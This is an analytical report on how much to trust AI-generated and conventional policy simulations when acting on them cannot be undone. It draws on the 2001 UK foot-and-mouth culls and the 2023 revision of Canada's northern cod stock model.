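# How much should decision makers trust AI-generated policy simulations that recommend irreversible action?

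## What are AI-generated policy simulations, and what makes an action irreversible?

A policy simulation uses a computer to estimate what would happen if a government, company or other body adopted a given policy. Epidemiologists use such simulations to compare lockdowns, and fisheries agencies use them to set catch limits. As Mulgan argues in *Knowledge Twins* (2026), every law and spending programme rests on some model, stated or unstated, of what causes what. A simulation states that model in enough detail for a computer to run it.

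Over the past few years, people have begun using AI at several stages of policy simulation, which makes an old problem more serious: how far to trust a forecast when acting on it is irreversible. An action is irreversible if its main effects can't be undone, or if undoing them would take too much money, effort or time to be worthwhile. Suppose a wildlife agency uses an AI-generated simulation in which the best option is to cut a wild herd from 800 animals to 150 before it outgrows its food. If the agency shoots the animals and the simulation was wrong, the agency can't bring them back.

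### Four things that go by the same name

In an LLM agent simulation, large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) simulate how people would behave. A developer gives the model a persona, such as a 62-year-old farmer, describes a policy, and records the behaviour the model generates for that farmer. Thousands of personas make a synthetic population. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) describes one such system with four parts: personas that match the population's demographics, a language model that produces their behaviour, a fitted layer that converts the model's probabilities into something measurable, such as travel under lockdown, and a comparison with real data from a later period. A good match with the real data may be partly due to the fitted layer rather than the personas, which can be poor stand-ins for people on their own. *How well synthetic samples replicate public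 opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

An emulator is a machine-learning model trained to reproduce the behaviour of a physical or ecological system, or of an older model of it. People usually build emulators for speed. A large climate model can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, while an emulator trained on its past runs can produce a similar result in seconds, so an analyst can try thousands of policies. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026) calls this approach mature but adds that the overhead of a complex AI emulator can cancel the time it saves. An emulator of an older model also reproduces that model's mistakes.

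AI can also write a conventional model in code that people can read. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system called ERA that works this way. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program, each version gets a numerical score, and a search procedure selects which versions to develop further. In a test on past data, ERA produced 14 models that beat the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for COVID-19 hospitalisations. However, readable code helps only if somebody reads it. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) warns that a structure proposed by an AI may reflect its training data and miss the logic of the system under study, and that the code may not match the model its users think they are running.

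Finally, a language model can forecast a policy's effects directly, in a number or a paragraph, without simulating a population or solving a set of equations. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses a language model to assess how far each policy option would reduce a given harm, alongside evaluations by participants and cost estimates by experts. Although the title includes the word "simulation", this part of the method has no equations for a critic to inspect. A critic can only compare the model's answers with what later happens, or rephrase the question and see whether the answers change.

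### From data to advice

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes the best-documented use of an LLM agent simulation by working officials. The researchers spent 16 months with a university's emergency preparedness team, and one result was a recommendation to open an unused exit at the northwest corner of the stadium during evacuations. Every step that led to this recommendation required someone to make a judgement.

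The researchers chose which problem to simulate based on the data available. They began with how students would react online to a lockdown announcement, but the emergency staff were sceptical because much of that talk happens in private channels and nobody had records to compare with the output. The project then moved to the graduation ceremony, which happens every year and which anyone can watch. In May 2025 the researchers recorded people leaving an ordinary ceremony without an emergency, so anyone who applies those recordings to an evacuation has to judge that a frightened crowd moves enough like a relaxed one.

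The next part is structure, meaning what the model contains and how those things affect one another. An early version had 500 students in a simplified stadium. A later one had 3,000, with aisles, bottlenecks and volunteer coordinators, and the staff trusted it enough to use its recordings in training before the May ceremony. At the real event, the researchers saw that more than half of the people were family or friends, and that the worst crowding arose where students went looking for them. The 3,000-student version had no families. The team rebuilt the model with nearly 13,000 agents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chooses the agents' destinations and writes their messages to one another, while fixed rules control their movement.

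After choosing a model's structure, a modeller normally fits the model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until the output matches past data. Someone must decide which data to match and how close the match must be. In the stadium project, staff decided largely by eye. In June 2025, three of them judged that the simulated crowd moved the way crowds at the ceremony usually do. The rebuilt model was compared with the same ceremony that had exposed the missing families, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a match with the following year's ceremony would have been.

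A simulation tests a plan only against the scenarios people choose to include, so weaknesses that would appear only in other emergencies go undetected. The team simulated severe weather and a bomb threat, varying the announcements and the coordinators' positions. The northwest exit helped in both emergencies, except when the threat was near that exit.

A simulation's recommendation also depends on the goal being maximised. The team scored each plan by the time it took 80% of the agents to get out, a threshold the staff routinely use. By that measure, the extra exit cut evacuation time by 23%, and moving the coordinators made little difference. But the measure ignores how long the last fifth of the crowd takes to get out, and that group may well include the people who walk slowly, so a different threshold might have ranked the plans differently.

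The last judgement is what to do with the ranked proposals. The staff immediately adopted the two that were easiest to reverse: training coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones, and using separate procedures for different emergencies. They sent the exit, the proposal supported by the 23% figure, to a formal feasibility review.

In this project, identifiable people made the choices and wrote them down. CGIAR, an international network for agricultural research, describes a policy agent in which a language model identifies what information is needed, software fetches documents or runs simulation models, and the language model interprets the results. Such a system makes the same judgements, possibly without any official noticing them.

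### Terms for arguing about models

Modellers have names for the ways this chain can go wrong and for the checks on it. The examples below come from an imaginary fishery, a typical subject for socio-ecological models, which cover people and a natural system acting on each other.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | Doubt about the numbers in a model whose equations are taken as given | Natural deaths might remove 10% of the fish each year, or 30% |
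| Structural uncertainty | Doubt about the equations, causes and boundaries of the model itself | The model has no seals in it, and seals may eat more fish than the boats catch |
| Fitting | Adjusting parameters until the output matches past data | An analyst changes the growth rate until the model retraces 30 years of catches |
| Overfitting | Matching the accidents of past data so closely that prediction of new cases gets worse | The curve passes through one freak year and misses the next five |
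| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and how often events occur | Of the years given a 20% chance of a poor catch, about one in five turns out poor |
| Out-of-sample test | Comparing predictions with data that played no part in building or fitting the model | An analyst fits the model to catches up to 2015 and checks it on 2016 to 2025 |
| Validation | Testing whether a model is good enough for a stated use | The model passes for setting next year's quota, which does not clear it for closing the fishery |

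Parameter uncertainty and structural uncertainty need different remedies. For uncertain parameters, an analyst can run the model many times with different values and report the spread of results. That spread doesn't reveal structural mistakes. In the stadium model, for example, changing the walking speeds would not have added the missing families.

ERA's hospitalisation forecasts illustrate the difference between fitting and out-of-sample testing. For each forecasting period in the 2024–25 season, Aygün and colleagues had the system choose a model by its performance over the preceding six weeks, then scored that model on the weeks that followed. The average error score was 26, against 29 for the CDC's combined forecast (lower is better). This test properly separates old data from new, but the researchers ran it afterwards, on data available in May 2025, while the rival teams had submitted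 their forecasts week by week during the season.

Validation always involves judgement as well as measurement. *LLM-based Evaluation Policy Extraction for Ecological Modeling* (2025) notes that experts commonly assess ecological models by looking at predicted curves, partly because standard error measures miss things they care about, such as whether seasonal cycles line up or how the system responds to extreme weather. Calling a model "validated" therefore tells readers little unless the intended use is stated.

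### Degrees of irreversibility

Extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible outcome. Releasing a self-spreading organism, such as a virus meant to control a pest, is close to irreversible. The people responsible can stop releasing the organism, but they may be unable to stop its spread, and its effects can keep growing.

Slaughter is harder to classify because its reversibility depends on what one counts. The animals' deaths are permanent, but a national herd may recover within a few years because farmers can breed or buy replacements, unless the dead animals belonged to a breed that lived nowhere else. Closing an industry is less irreversible. A country can reopen a fishery or a shipyard, but after ten years this amounts to starting a new industry, because the workers have found other jobs and the buyers have found other suppliers.

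Much government policy can be reversed, but slow feedback makes reversal more expensive. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a 2014 British reform that handed low- and medium-risk offenders on probation to 21 private companies, paid by results. The Ministry of Justice ran no pilot. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, so officials had no early sign of trouble. The number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million and could not undo crimes that people had committed in the meantime.

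Waiting can be irreversible too. An agency that spends a year collecting better data on a livestock disease may find that it has spread to ten times as many farms, and a government that waits for certainty about a declining species may not get it until after the species' last breeding season. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known option value. A delay preserves that value only if the choice is still available when the delay ends.

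### Who uses these tools in 2026

Governments use AI in policymaking less than the publicity suggests, and most of what they use does not simulate anything. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 13 of 36 member countries used AI to support policymaking in 2025, up from 11 of 33 in 2023 (the 2025 data exclude the United States and Germany). Its example is Parlex, a British tool for searching what members of parliament have said. Policy Atlas, from the British foundation Nesta, is also a search tool that finds and summarises research evidence. It has 40 users at the UK health department, according to *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026).

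GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* (2026) describes Echo, an app in which AI personas built from transcripts of real focus groups react to draft announcements. In a trial on a S$2 billion wage subsidy, the persona of a small-business owner objected to the cost and paperwork, and another persona asked what would change once the subsidy ended. The agency calls these responses hypotheses, says they do not represent public opinion, and wants officials to take the questions to real focus groups. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small American experiment in which a language model drafted a strategy against violent crime and revised it after comments from virtual stakeholders. The commentary concludes that the drafts were suited only to starting a discussion.

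The companies that sell simulated people promise much more. Simile, a Californian start-up, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the pharmacy and insurance group CVS Health used 400,000 of its "twins" to study how to get patients to take their medicine, and that the claimed accuracy of 85–99% is the company's own figure. CVS also has a financial interest in Simile through its venture arm, according to CFi.CN's *AI公司Simile五个月估值达20亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Simile's rival Aaru is valued at nearly $1 billion, and its users include McDonald's and the accounting firm EY. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026) reports that Aaru reproduced a complex EY survey in a day with closely matching results. But Aaru got the 2024 US presidential election wrong, and the same article notes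 that the industry has no common standard of accuracy.

Sales to governments are harder to find. Electric Twin, a British firm, advertises 96% accuracy. In Government Transformation's *Permission to go* (2026), its co-founder Ben Warner suggests how the Treasury and the energy ministry could use the product, but says that selling to Whitehall is very difficult. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) asserts that public institutions are increasingly using AI to anticipate reactions to policy, but doesn't name one. When Li and colleagues wrote up the stadium project, they knew of no earlier case of policymakers making LLM agent simulations part of their practice.

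No irreversible policy decision is publicly known to have relied on any of these tools. The documented uses concern draft messages, volunteer training and consumer research, all of which people can quickly revise. But the public record is thin. Only 6 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey keep an open register of the algorithms their governments use, and only 14 require a risk assessment before an AI system goes into service, so a government could rely on a simulation for a much larger decision without outsiders knowing.

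## What happened when models supported the mass slaughter of livestock in 2001?

In spring 2001 the British government ordered the slaughter of livestock on thousands of farms with no known infection, partly because computer models of foot-and-mouth disease indicated that the epidemic would otherwise grow much larger. The epidemic was one of the first in which modellers helped set policy while the disease was still spreading (Kahn, *Modeling disease spread*, 2009). Researchers wrote the models' equations themselves, without AI, and other researchers have had more than twenty years to check them, but specialists still disagree about whether the slaughter was necessary.

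### The outbreak and the culls

Foot-and-mouth is a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. It seldom kills adult animals, but it causes pain and sometimes lasting ill health, and a country that has it loses much of its meat and livestock exports. Vets suspected the disease at an Essex abattoir on 19 February 2001, and a laboratory confirmed it the next day. By then at least 57 farms had the virus, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002). Infected sheep often show no symptoms, and dealers had been moving sheep around the country in enormous numbers. The agriculture ministry banned all livestock movements on 23 February.

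The traditional response to foot-and-mouth disease is to kill every susceptible animal on an infected farm and on its "dangerous contacts", which are farms a vet has a specific reason to suspect, for instance because the same lorry visited both. In March 2001 the vets fell behind. By 11 March there were 164 confirmed cases, and over 40,000 carcasses lay rotting in Cumbria, the worst-hit county, according to the official Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002). That day the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, told a television interviewer he was "absolutely certain" the disease was under control. The next day his own scientists reported internally that their computer models tentatively predicted 1,000 to 2,000 cases in total. The final count was 2,026, just above that range.

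Officials then added two policies that extended culling well beyond known contacts. The 3 km cull, which began on 22 March, covered sheep within 3 km of infected farms in north Cumbria and south-west Scotland, because officials thought many flocks had undetected infections. The contiguous cull covered all susceptible animals on farms next to an infected one, whether or not a vet saw any sign of exposure.

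Only the contiguous cull, of these two, came from mathematical modelling, according to Alex Donaldson's *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (2016). Donaldson ran the Pirbright Laboratory, which diagnosed the disease, and sat on the government's scientific advisory group. He says four teams of modellers dominated the group's discussion, and that the model that drove the cull came from Imperial College London. The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease* reports that Imperial's calculations favoured killing sick animals within 24 hours and then clearing livestock from the surrounding 1.5 km.

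On 21 March modellers met at the Food Standards Agency and concluded that the epidemic was out of control. Kahn reports that they expected thousands more cases and thought the peak might not come until early May. Two days later the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, announced a policy of killing the animals on infected farms within 24 hours and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours. Field staff began carrying it out in the last days of March.

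Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, break down the farms that lost animals to disease control:

| Reason for slaughter | Farms |
|---|---|
| Reported infection | 2,026 |
| Dangerous contact | 1,423 |
| Next to an infected farm | 3,619 |
| 3 km cull | 2,980 |
| Other local culls | 280 |
| Total | 10,328 |

These culls killed about 3.5 million sheep, 592,000 cattle and 143,000 pigs. Another 2.3 million animals were slaughtered on welfare grounds, mostly because the movement ban had left them without pasture or a buyer. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) puts the number of deaths much higher, at about ten million. The government relaxed the contiguous cull in late April, after the press publicised the story of a calf that had survived under a heap of carcasses in Devon. The last case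 was on 30 September.

### How the Warwick model calculates infection

The model that researchers have since tested most openly isn't Imperial's. Matt Keeling and colleagues built it during the epidemic, and a group at the University of Warwick has developed it since, with others. It treats each farm as a point on a map with a certain number of sheep and cattle. For every pair of farms, it calculates the rate at which an infectious farm *i* infects a susceptible farm *j*:

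$$\text{rate}_{ij} = \left(S_{\text{sheep}}N_{\text{sheep},j}^{\,p_s} + S_{\text{cow}}N_{\text{cow},j}^{\,p_c}\right)\times\left(T_{\text{sheep}}N_{\text{sheep},i}^{\,q_s} + T_{\text{cow}}N_{\text{cow},i}^{\,q_c}\right)\times K(d_{ij})$$

The bracket for farm *j* measures susceptibility, or how easily the farm catches the disease. *N* is the number of animals of each species, and *S* is how susceptible that species is. The modellers set *S* to 1 for sheep, and the fitted value for cattle in Cumbria is 5.7. The powers, *p*, are below 1, so susceptibility grows more slowly than herd size. With the Cumbrian value of 0.41 for cattle, doubling the number of cattle raises a cattle farm's susceptibility by about a third. With the fitted values for both species, a Cumbrian farm with 100 cattle is about 15 times as susceptible as one with 100 sheep.

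The bracket for farm *i* has the same form but measures transmissibility, or how much infection the farm passes on. *T* is each species' contribution, and the power *q* again dampens the effect of large herds.

*K* is the kernel, a curve that lowers the risk as the distance *d* between the two farms grows. Keeling's team estimated it by tracing how infection had passed between farms. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* (Flood, Porphyre and colleagues, 2013) reports that the curve puts about half of all transmission within 3 km of an infected farm once the movement ban was in place. The kernel depends only on distance, so it gives two farms on opposite banks of a river the same risk of infecting each other as two that share a fence, provided the farmhouses are equally far apart.

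The simulation uses these rates and an element of chance to determine which farms catch the disease, then removes farms as the culls would have done. In the formula, killing the neighbours' animals can limit the spread because an empty farm has an *N* of zero, so it can neither catch the disease nor pass it on, and the nearest farms have the highest values of *K*. Whether this saves more farms than it empties depends on how large the fitted numbers are.

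Those numbers reflect more than biology, because they also make up for things the equations leave out. The same virus was circulating everywhere, yet under the fitted values a Scottish farm with 100 cattle is about six times as susceptible as one with 100 sheep, while in Wales the cattle farm is less than half as susceptible as the sheep farm. Tildesley and colleagues attribute such regional differences partly to farming practices and partly to the way the formula approximates the effect of herd size.

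The model also has to identify which farms are neighbours. The modellers had no national map of field boundaries, so they drew a polygon around each farmhouse based on the farm's area and treated farms with touching polygons as neighbours. Flood and colleagues compared this method with real field maps in two parts of Scotland. On a scale where 0 means no ability to tell neighbours from other farms and 1 means perfect agreement, it scored a respectable 0.62 to 0.74, while counting every farm within 1 km as a neighbour scored about 0.3. But some of the farms that lose their animals in the simulation would not really have been next to an infected farm.

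### Testing the model on individual farms

In their 2008 paper, Tildesley and colleagues fitted the model to the 2001 totals of farms and animals in each of five regions, without using data on which farms were involved. They then checked whether the model correctly identified those farms. This was an out-of-sample test of the farms' identities, but the model had already been fitted to totals from the same epidemic. The researchers also started the simulations from the farms that had the virus on 23 February, a list nobody had that day because they worked it out from cases that farmers and vets reported later.

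On average, the model gave 92.46% of farms the right final status (reported as infected, culled, or untouched). Labelling every farm untouched would have been more accurate. Of the 188,496 livestock farms in the data, 10,328 were affected, so that label would have been right for the other 178,168, or roughly 94.5%. This calculation uses the paper's counts but is not one of its results, though the researchers do warn that untouched farms dominate their overall score. A minister can learn almost nothing from the model's 92.46%, because a rule that misses every affected farm, and is therefore useless, would score higher.

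The figures for infected farms are more informative. Over the whole epidemic, the model identified about 12% of the farms that reported infection. Over two-week periods it identified between 4% and 10%, and the paper's summary gives an overall range of 5 to 15%. Choosing 2,026 farms at random would have identified only about 1%. However, much of the model's advantage over chance came from separating badly hit regions from untouched ones. Across Great Britain, the odds of a real report were about 13 times as high for farms that reported infection in the simulation as for other farms. Within Cumbria, where the model would have been most useful, they were only 1.9 times as high.

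The researchers argue that nobody could have done much better, because chance plays such a large part in where the virus spreads. The next farm infected can depend on which tractor a bit of contaminated mud happens to stick to, and no model can predict that. To measure the effect of chance, they compared pairs of simulated epidemics with identical parameters. One run identified only 13.5% of the cases in another, hardly more than the 12% the model identified in the real epidemic.

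This defence of the low score is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model is right. A model that scattered 2,026 infections across the map at random would identify about 1% of the real cases and about 1% of the cases in another of its own runs, so it would pass the same comparison. Tildesley and colleagues acknowledge this problem and answer it with separate evidence that their model reproduces the general geography of the epidemic. They also show that pooling many runs helps. When they selected the farms infected most often across 250 simulations, they identified a quarter of the real cases while predicting about the right number of cases overall.

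The model predicted the culls less accurately. It identified 20 to 25% of the farms where officials killed animals as a precaution, whereas the farms culled in two simulated epidemics could overlap by more than 60% over short periods. The researchers think this is because the simulation starts each policy on a fixed date and applies it by rule, while in 2001 vets and officials used their judgement and argued over individual farms.

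A minister deciding on a cull needs to know how many farms would lose their animals with the cull and how many without it, not which farms will fall ill. The 2001 epidemic happened with a cull, so even a detailed comparison with its data cannot directly check a model's estimate of the losses without one.

### Did the contiguous cull work?

Kitching and colleagues describe the cull as the product of "unvalidated predictive models" and accuse its supporters of "scientific opportunism". Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011) argue in *Destructive tension* that the movement ban and traditional slaughter had already brought the spread under control seven days before the contiguous cull began. They say that the 3 km cull also came too late, and that blood tests on the sheep killed in it found infection in only one flock. They criticize the models for relying on data from dissimilar epidemics,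 inaccurate livestock numbers, and highly improbable assumptions about when infected herds give off virus and how much.

The complaint about livestock numbers is easy to believe. About 46,000 of the 188,496 farms in the later Warwick data were missing from the June 2000 census, and officials first told the prime minister's office that a million sheep had moved in the run-up to the outbreak, then doubled the figure. The biological complaint is strongest against Imperial's model. Donaldson says that it ignored which species a farm kept and assumed that a whole herd became infected at once and gave off the maximum amount of virus until slaughter. The Warwick formula separates sheep from cattle and its results still support the cull, so ignoring species can't fully explain why the models supported it. But the Warwick formula also treats a farm as equally infectious from one day to the next. The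 researchers say that the 2001 data are too poor to show whether infectiousness changed.

Timing is the critics' best argument. In a debate summarised by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2002), one speaker cited the epidemiologist Richard Doll's rule that an effect must follow its supposed cause at a suitable interval. Instructions for the contiguous cull reached local control centres eight days after the epidemic peaked, so the cull can't have started the decline. The cull could still have sped up the decline, because the epidemic went on for six months after March and thousands of farms lost their animals in that time. Both the critics and the modellers could be right if older methods started the decline and the cull then made the epidemic smaller.

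Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, tried to estimate how much smaller. They ran a version of the Warwick model from the 2001 starting conditions under different policies, all of which included the slaughter of infected farms and dangerous contacts. The farm totals below include farms culled as a precaution.

| Simulated policy | Farms losing livestock: average (95% range) | Average length in days |
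|---|---|---|
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 (9,499–16,188) | 346 |
| Cull of the lowest-risk neighbours | 11,405 (9,105–13,186) | 234 |
| Cull of neighbours at random | 10,413 (8,504–11,796) | 208 |
| Cull of all neighbours | 9,223 (7,525–11,040) | 195 |
| No contiguous cull, but slaughter within 24 and 48 hours | 11,894 (8,758–14,590) | 314 |

The real epidemic lasted 220 days, and 10,598 farms lost livestock by this paper's count. The researchers place the actual policy between the low-risk and the random cull, because officials tended to kill animals on small sheep farms although cattle farms were at greater risk. On these figures, the contiguous cull spared 1,700 to 2,700 farms on average, and better targeting would have spared another 1,000 to 2,000.

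In the same table, the simulated range for an epidemic with no contiguous cull runs from 9,499 to 16,188 farms. The true figure of 10,598 falls inside that range, so the real outcome is little evidence of whether the cull made a difference. The difference between the policies appears only in averages over many simulated epidemics, and those averages depend on the model being accurate.

The critics' objection also applies to the reanalysis, because its model descends from one of the 2001 models, Keeling co-wrote it, and its parameters come from the same epidemic. The researchers did, however, vary the kernel. They found that when local transmission is weak, the best policy is to kill animals only on infected farms and dangerous contacts. Above a critical level of transmission, it is better to kill the animals on every neighbouring farm as well. Their fitted values for 2001 are above that level,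 so the dispute is largely about whether those values are right.

The fitted values might be too high. Vets often declared a farm infected on clinical signs alone. Laboratories tested 1,720 samples from such farms and confirmed infection in 1,320, so the model may be treating some healthy farms as evidence of local spread. The formula also has no term for farmers and officials becoming more careful. The National Audit Office found that much stricter hygiene controls later in the year were important in ending the outbreak, and Mansley and colleagues say the same. If the rate of infection fell for that reason, a model with a constant rate would tend to overstate how much the culls contributed to the decline.

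Some districts culled far more neighbouring farms per case than others, but comparing them doesn't settle whether the culling reduced infections. The control centre at Carlisle, in Cumbria, had the lowest rate of "at-risk" culling and by far the most cases. The low rate of culling may have led to more cases, or the centre may have culled fewer neighbouring farms per case because it was overwhelmed.

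Official bodies also disagreed. The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry concluded that both culls helped control the disease, while a European Parliament committee called the effect of the contiguous cull "controversial and doubtful" in draft conclusions, according to The Independent's *Cull of 6.5m animals 'may not have affected' spread of foot-and-mouth*. Neil Ferguson of the Imperial team told Scientific American, in *Aggressive Culling Could Have Saved More Animals from Foot and Mouth*, that the team's later analysis "clearly shows the need for a rapid and complete contiguous culling policy".

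In May 2025, the British government's scientific advisers recommended, with high confidence, killing animals on infected farms within 24 hours and on dangerous contacts within 48 hours (*Precautionary SAGE on UK Preparedness for a Potential Foot-and-Mouth (FMD) Disease Outbreak*, 2025). They warned against confusing this with contiguous culling, the other part of the 2001 policy, which they neither endorsed nor rejected. Their estimate that prompt slaughter would have reduced the number of infected farms in 2001 to 57% of the actual number comes from Keeling's 2001 paper. They wanted a new model, which they expected to take three to five years.

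The evidence makes it plausible that the contiguous cull reduced the number of farms that lost livestock, but the only estimates of how much come from models that assume the kind of local spread the critics dispute.

### What people could have known in March 2001

The ministers who approved the cull could see that reported cases had risen from 164 on 11 March to 479 by 22 March, and that the backlog of animals awaiting slaughter was growing. This evidence made it reasonable to believe that the epidemic was out of control.

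A farm entered the figures only after its animals fell ill and somebody noticed, so a drop in new infections took days to appear. On the evening of 21 March, Roy Anderson of Imperial College told the BBC that the infection was "not going to peak for many weeks". According to Donaldson, analysis after the epidemic showed that the spread had peaked nationally by that day. Reported cases did not peak until late March and early April, so a government that waited for them to fall before deciding might have had to wait two weeks.

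If cases had kept growing as they did between 11 and 22 March, a two-week delay would have let them rise from 479 to about 1,900. If the critics are right about when the epidemic peaked, growth on that scale was no longer possible, but nobody could have assured ministers of that at the time.

The models' weaknesses were easier to discover. When the scientific group discussed the contiguous cull, Donaldson and his Pirbright colleague Paul Kitching objected to it, arguing that Imperial's model ignored differences between species. The modellers knew they had built their tools in a hurry. *Foot and Mouth Disease*, the University of Warwick team's account of its own work, describes the estimation of parameters in 2001 as "somewhat ad-hoc". Nobody had tested these models on an earlier outbreak in which, as in 2001, sheep spread the disease widely before anyone noticed.

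Some of the missing evidence could have come from the culled animals. The 3 km cull was based on a suspicion that sheep were carrying the disease undetected, and it continued until mid-May. Blood tests on the first flocks killed might have shown within weeks that undetected infection was rare, early enough to spare some of the remaining flocks, although the laboratories were already struggling with their workload.

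The ministry could have postponed the contiguous cull and still pursued the 24-hour target for infected farms, which both Donaldson and the modellers accepted. In the 2009 simulations, meeting the 24- and 48-hour targets without any contiguous cull spared about 1,250 farms on average, roughly 70% of the number spared by a contiguous cull of low-risk neighbours at the slower pace of 2001. A shortage of vets, which the ministry did not overcome until mid-April, made the targets hard to meet, and Donaldson says the contiguous cull drew vets away from more urgent work.

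## Can a change in a model's structure reverse its advice?

A change in a model's structure can reverse its advice even when its estimate of the animal population changes little. This happened in October 2023, when Canadian government scientists replaced their model of northern cod, the Atlantic cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. The old model estimated the 2021 stock at 411,000 tonnes of spawning fish, and the new one estimated it at 368,000. But the scientists also adopted a much lower danger threshold, so the stock went from about half the old threshold to 16% above the new one. The next year the government lifted a moratorium on commercial fishing that had begun in 1992.

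### How the assessments missed the collapse

Northern cod catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to 138,500 by 1978, then recovered briefly in the 1980s. Jake Rice, a former chief scientist at Fisheries and Oceans Canada, which managed the fishery, told the website Sustainable Fisheries UW that the first warnings came in the assessments of 1985 and 1986. Offshore catches were soaring while inshore fishers had some of their worst summers in a generation, and the scientists couldn't explain why. On 2 July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work.

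The assessments before the closure had overestimated the stock. One danger was a structural assumption about commercial catch rates, which in its simplest form is:

$$\text{catch per hour} = q \times B$$

*B* is the biomass of fish in the sea, and *q* is the share of it that a boat catches in an hour. If *q* is constant, the catch rate halves when the stock halves, so the decline is easy to see. But crews raise *q* by looking for the densest shoals and buying better equipment. If *q* doubles while *B* halves, the catch rate stays the same and the stock appears healthy. Collecting more catch data doesn't help, because the mistake is the equation's assumption that *q* is constant. Overestimating the stock leads to quotas that are too high, and optimistic long-term forecasts encourage companies to build more boats and processing plants than the stock can support.

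### A lower danger threshold

Canada calls the danger threshold for a fish stock the limit reference point. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2024) explained in a briefing that a stock below this point is suffering serious harm and is in the "Critical Zone", where the policy is to hold fishing to the lowest possible level. The law also requires a rebuilding plan for a stock at or below its limit, according to slides from the Northern Cod Working Group (2023). The department was drafting such a plan for northern cod when it called the October 2023 review.

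Until then, the limit had been the average spawning biomass of the 1980s, the last period that produced a medium number of young fish. The old model started in 1983. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) describes how scientists extended it back to 1954 with old catch and tagging records. They also added surveys of juvenile cod and linked cod deaths to the supply of capelin, a small fish that cod eat. With the longer record, they could estimate how the number of young fish, *R*, depends on the spawning biomass, *S*:

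$$R = \frac{aS}{1+bS}$$

When there are few spawners, more spawners produce more young. As *S* grows, the curve flattens towards a maximum. The scientists combined this curve with data on how fast cod grow, mature and die, and calculated the largest catch that boats could take year after year. The spawning biomass that would support this catch is called $B_{MSY}$, where MSY stands for maximum sustainable yield. The new limit is 40% of it:

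$$\text{status} = \frac{S}{0.4 \times B_{MSY}}$$

A status below 1 puts the stock in the Critical Zone. Since September 2025, a status above 2 (80% of $B_{MSY}$) has put it in the Healthy Zone, and anything in between is in the Cautious Zone.

The status can therefore improve because there are more fish or because $B_{MSY}$ has fallen. $B_{MSY}$ depends heavily on natural mortality, the rate at which cod die from causes other than fishing. When the estimate of natural mortality rises, $B_{MSY}$ and the limit both fall, so the same number of fish gets a better status even though cod are estimated to be dying faster. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) warns of this and notes that the limit had been falling as scientists added data.

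The table shows successive official estimates for the same two years. Dividing each biomass by its status gives the limit in use at the time.

| Assessment | Limit (thousand tonnes) | 2021 stock (thousand tonnes) | 2021 status | 2024 stock (thousand tonnes) | 2024 status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 790 | 411 | 0.52 | – | – |
| 2023 review | 317 | 368 | 1.16 | – | – |
| 2024 | 276 | 423 | 1.53 | 342 | 1.24 |
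| 2025 | 260 | 467 | 1.80 | 444 | 1.71 |
| 2026 | 238 | – | – | 338 | 1.42 |

The 2023 review cut the limit by about 60%. (The 2024 assessment describes the old limit as "roughly 40% higher" than the new one, but by the department's figures it was two and a half times as high.) The limit then fell by another quarter in three years, with no further change in its definition. Between the 2024 and 2026 assessments, the estimate of the 2024 stock fell by 1%, but its status rose from 1.24 to 1.42, entirely because the limit was lower.

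Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) acknowledges that successive assessments have generally made the stock look healthier by more than the change in biomass justifies.

### From reopening to "healthy"

The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,947 tonnes. In March of that year, its scientists had estimated a 22% chance that the stock was still in the Critical Zone and a 62% chance that it would shrink by 2027 even without fishing. The government doubled the quota to 38,000 tonnes in June 2025 and raised it by 55%, to 59,000 tonnes, in June 2026. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) attributes the second increase to the stock being in the Healthy Zone for the first time since the moratorium, but doesn't mention that the thresholds for the zones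 had moved.

The 2026 assessment puts the stock at 542,000 tonnes, 2.28 times the limit, with a 70% probability of being in the Healthy Zone. Under the pre-2023 limit, the same stock would be in the Critical Zone, at 69% of the limit. Under the limit as calculated in 2024, it would just miss the Healthy Zone, which would have started at about 552,000 tonnes. The 70% probability accounts for uncertainty within the current model, but not the possibility that a different definition of the limit would have been better.

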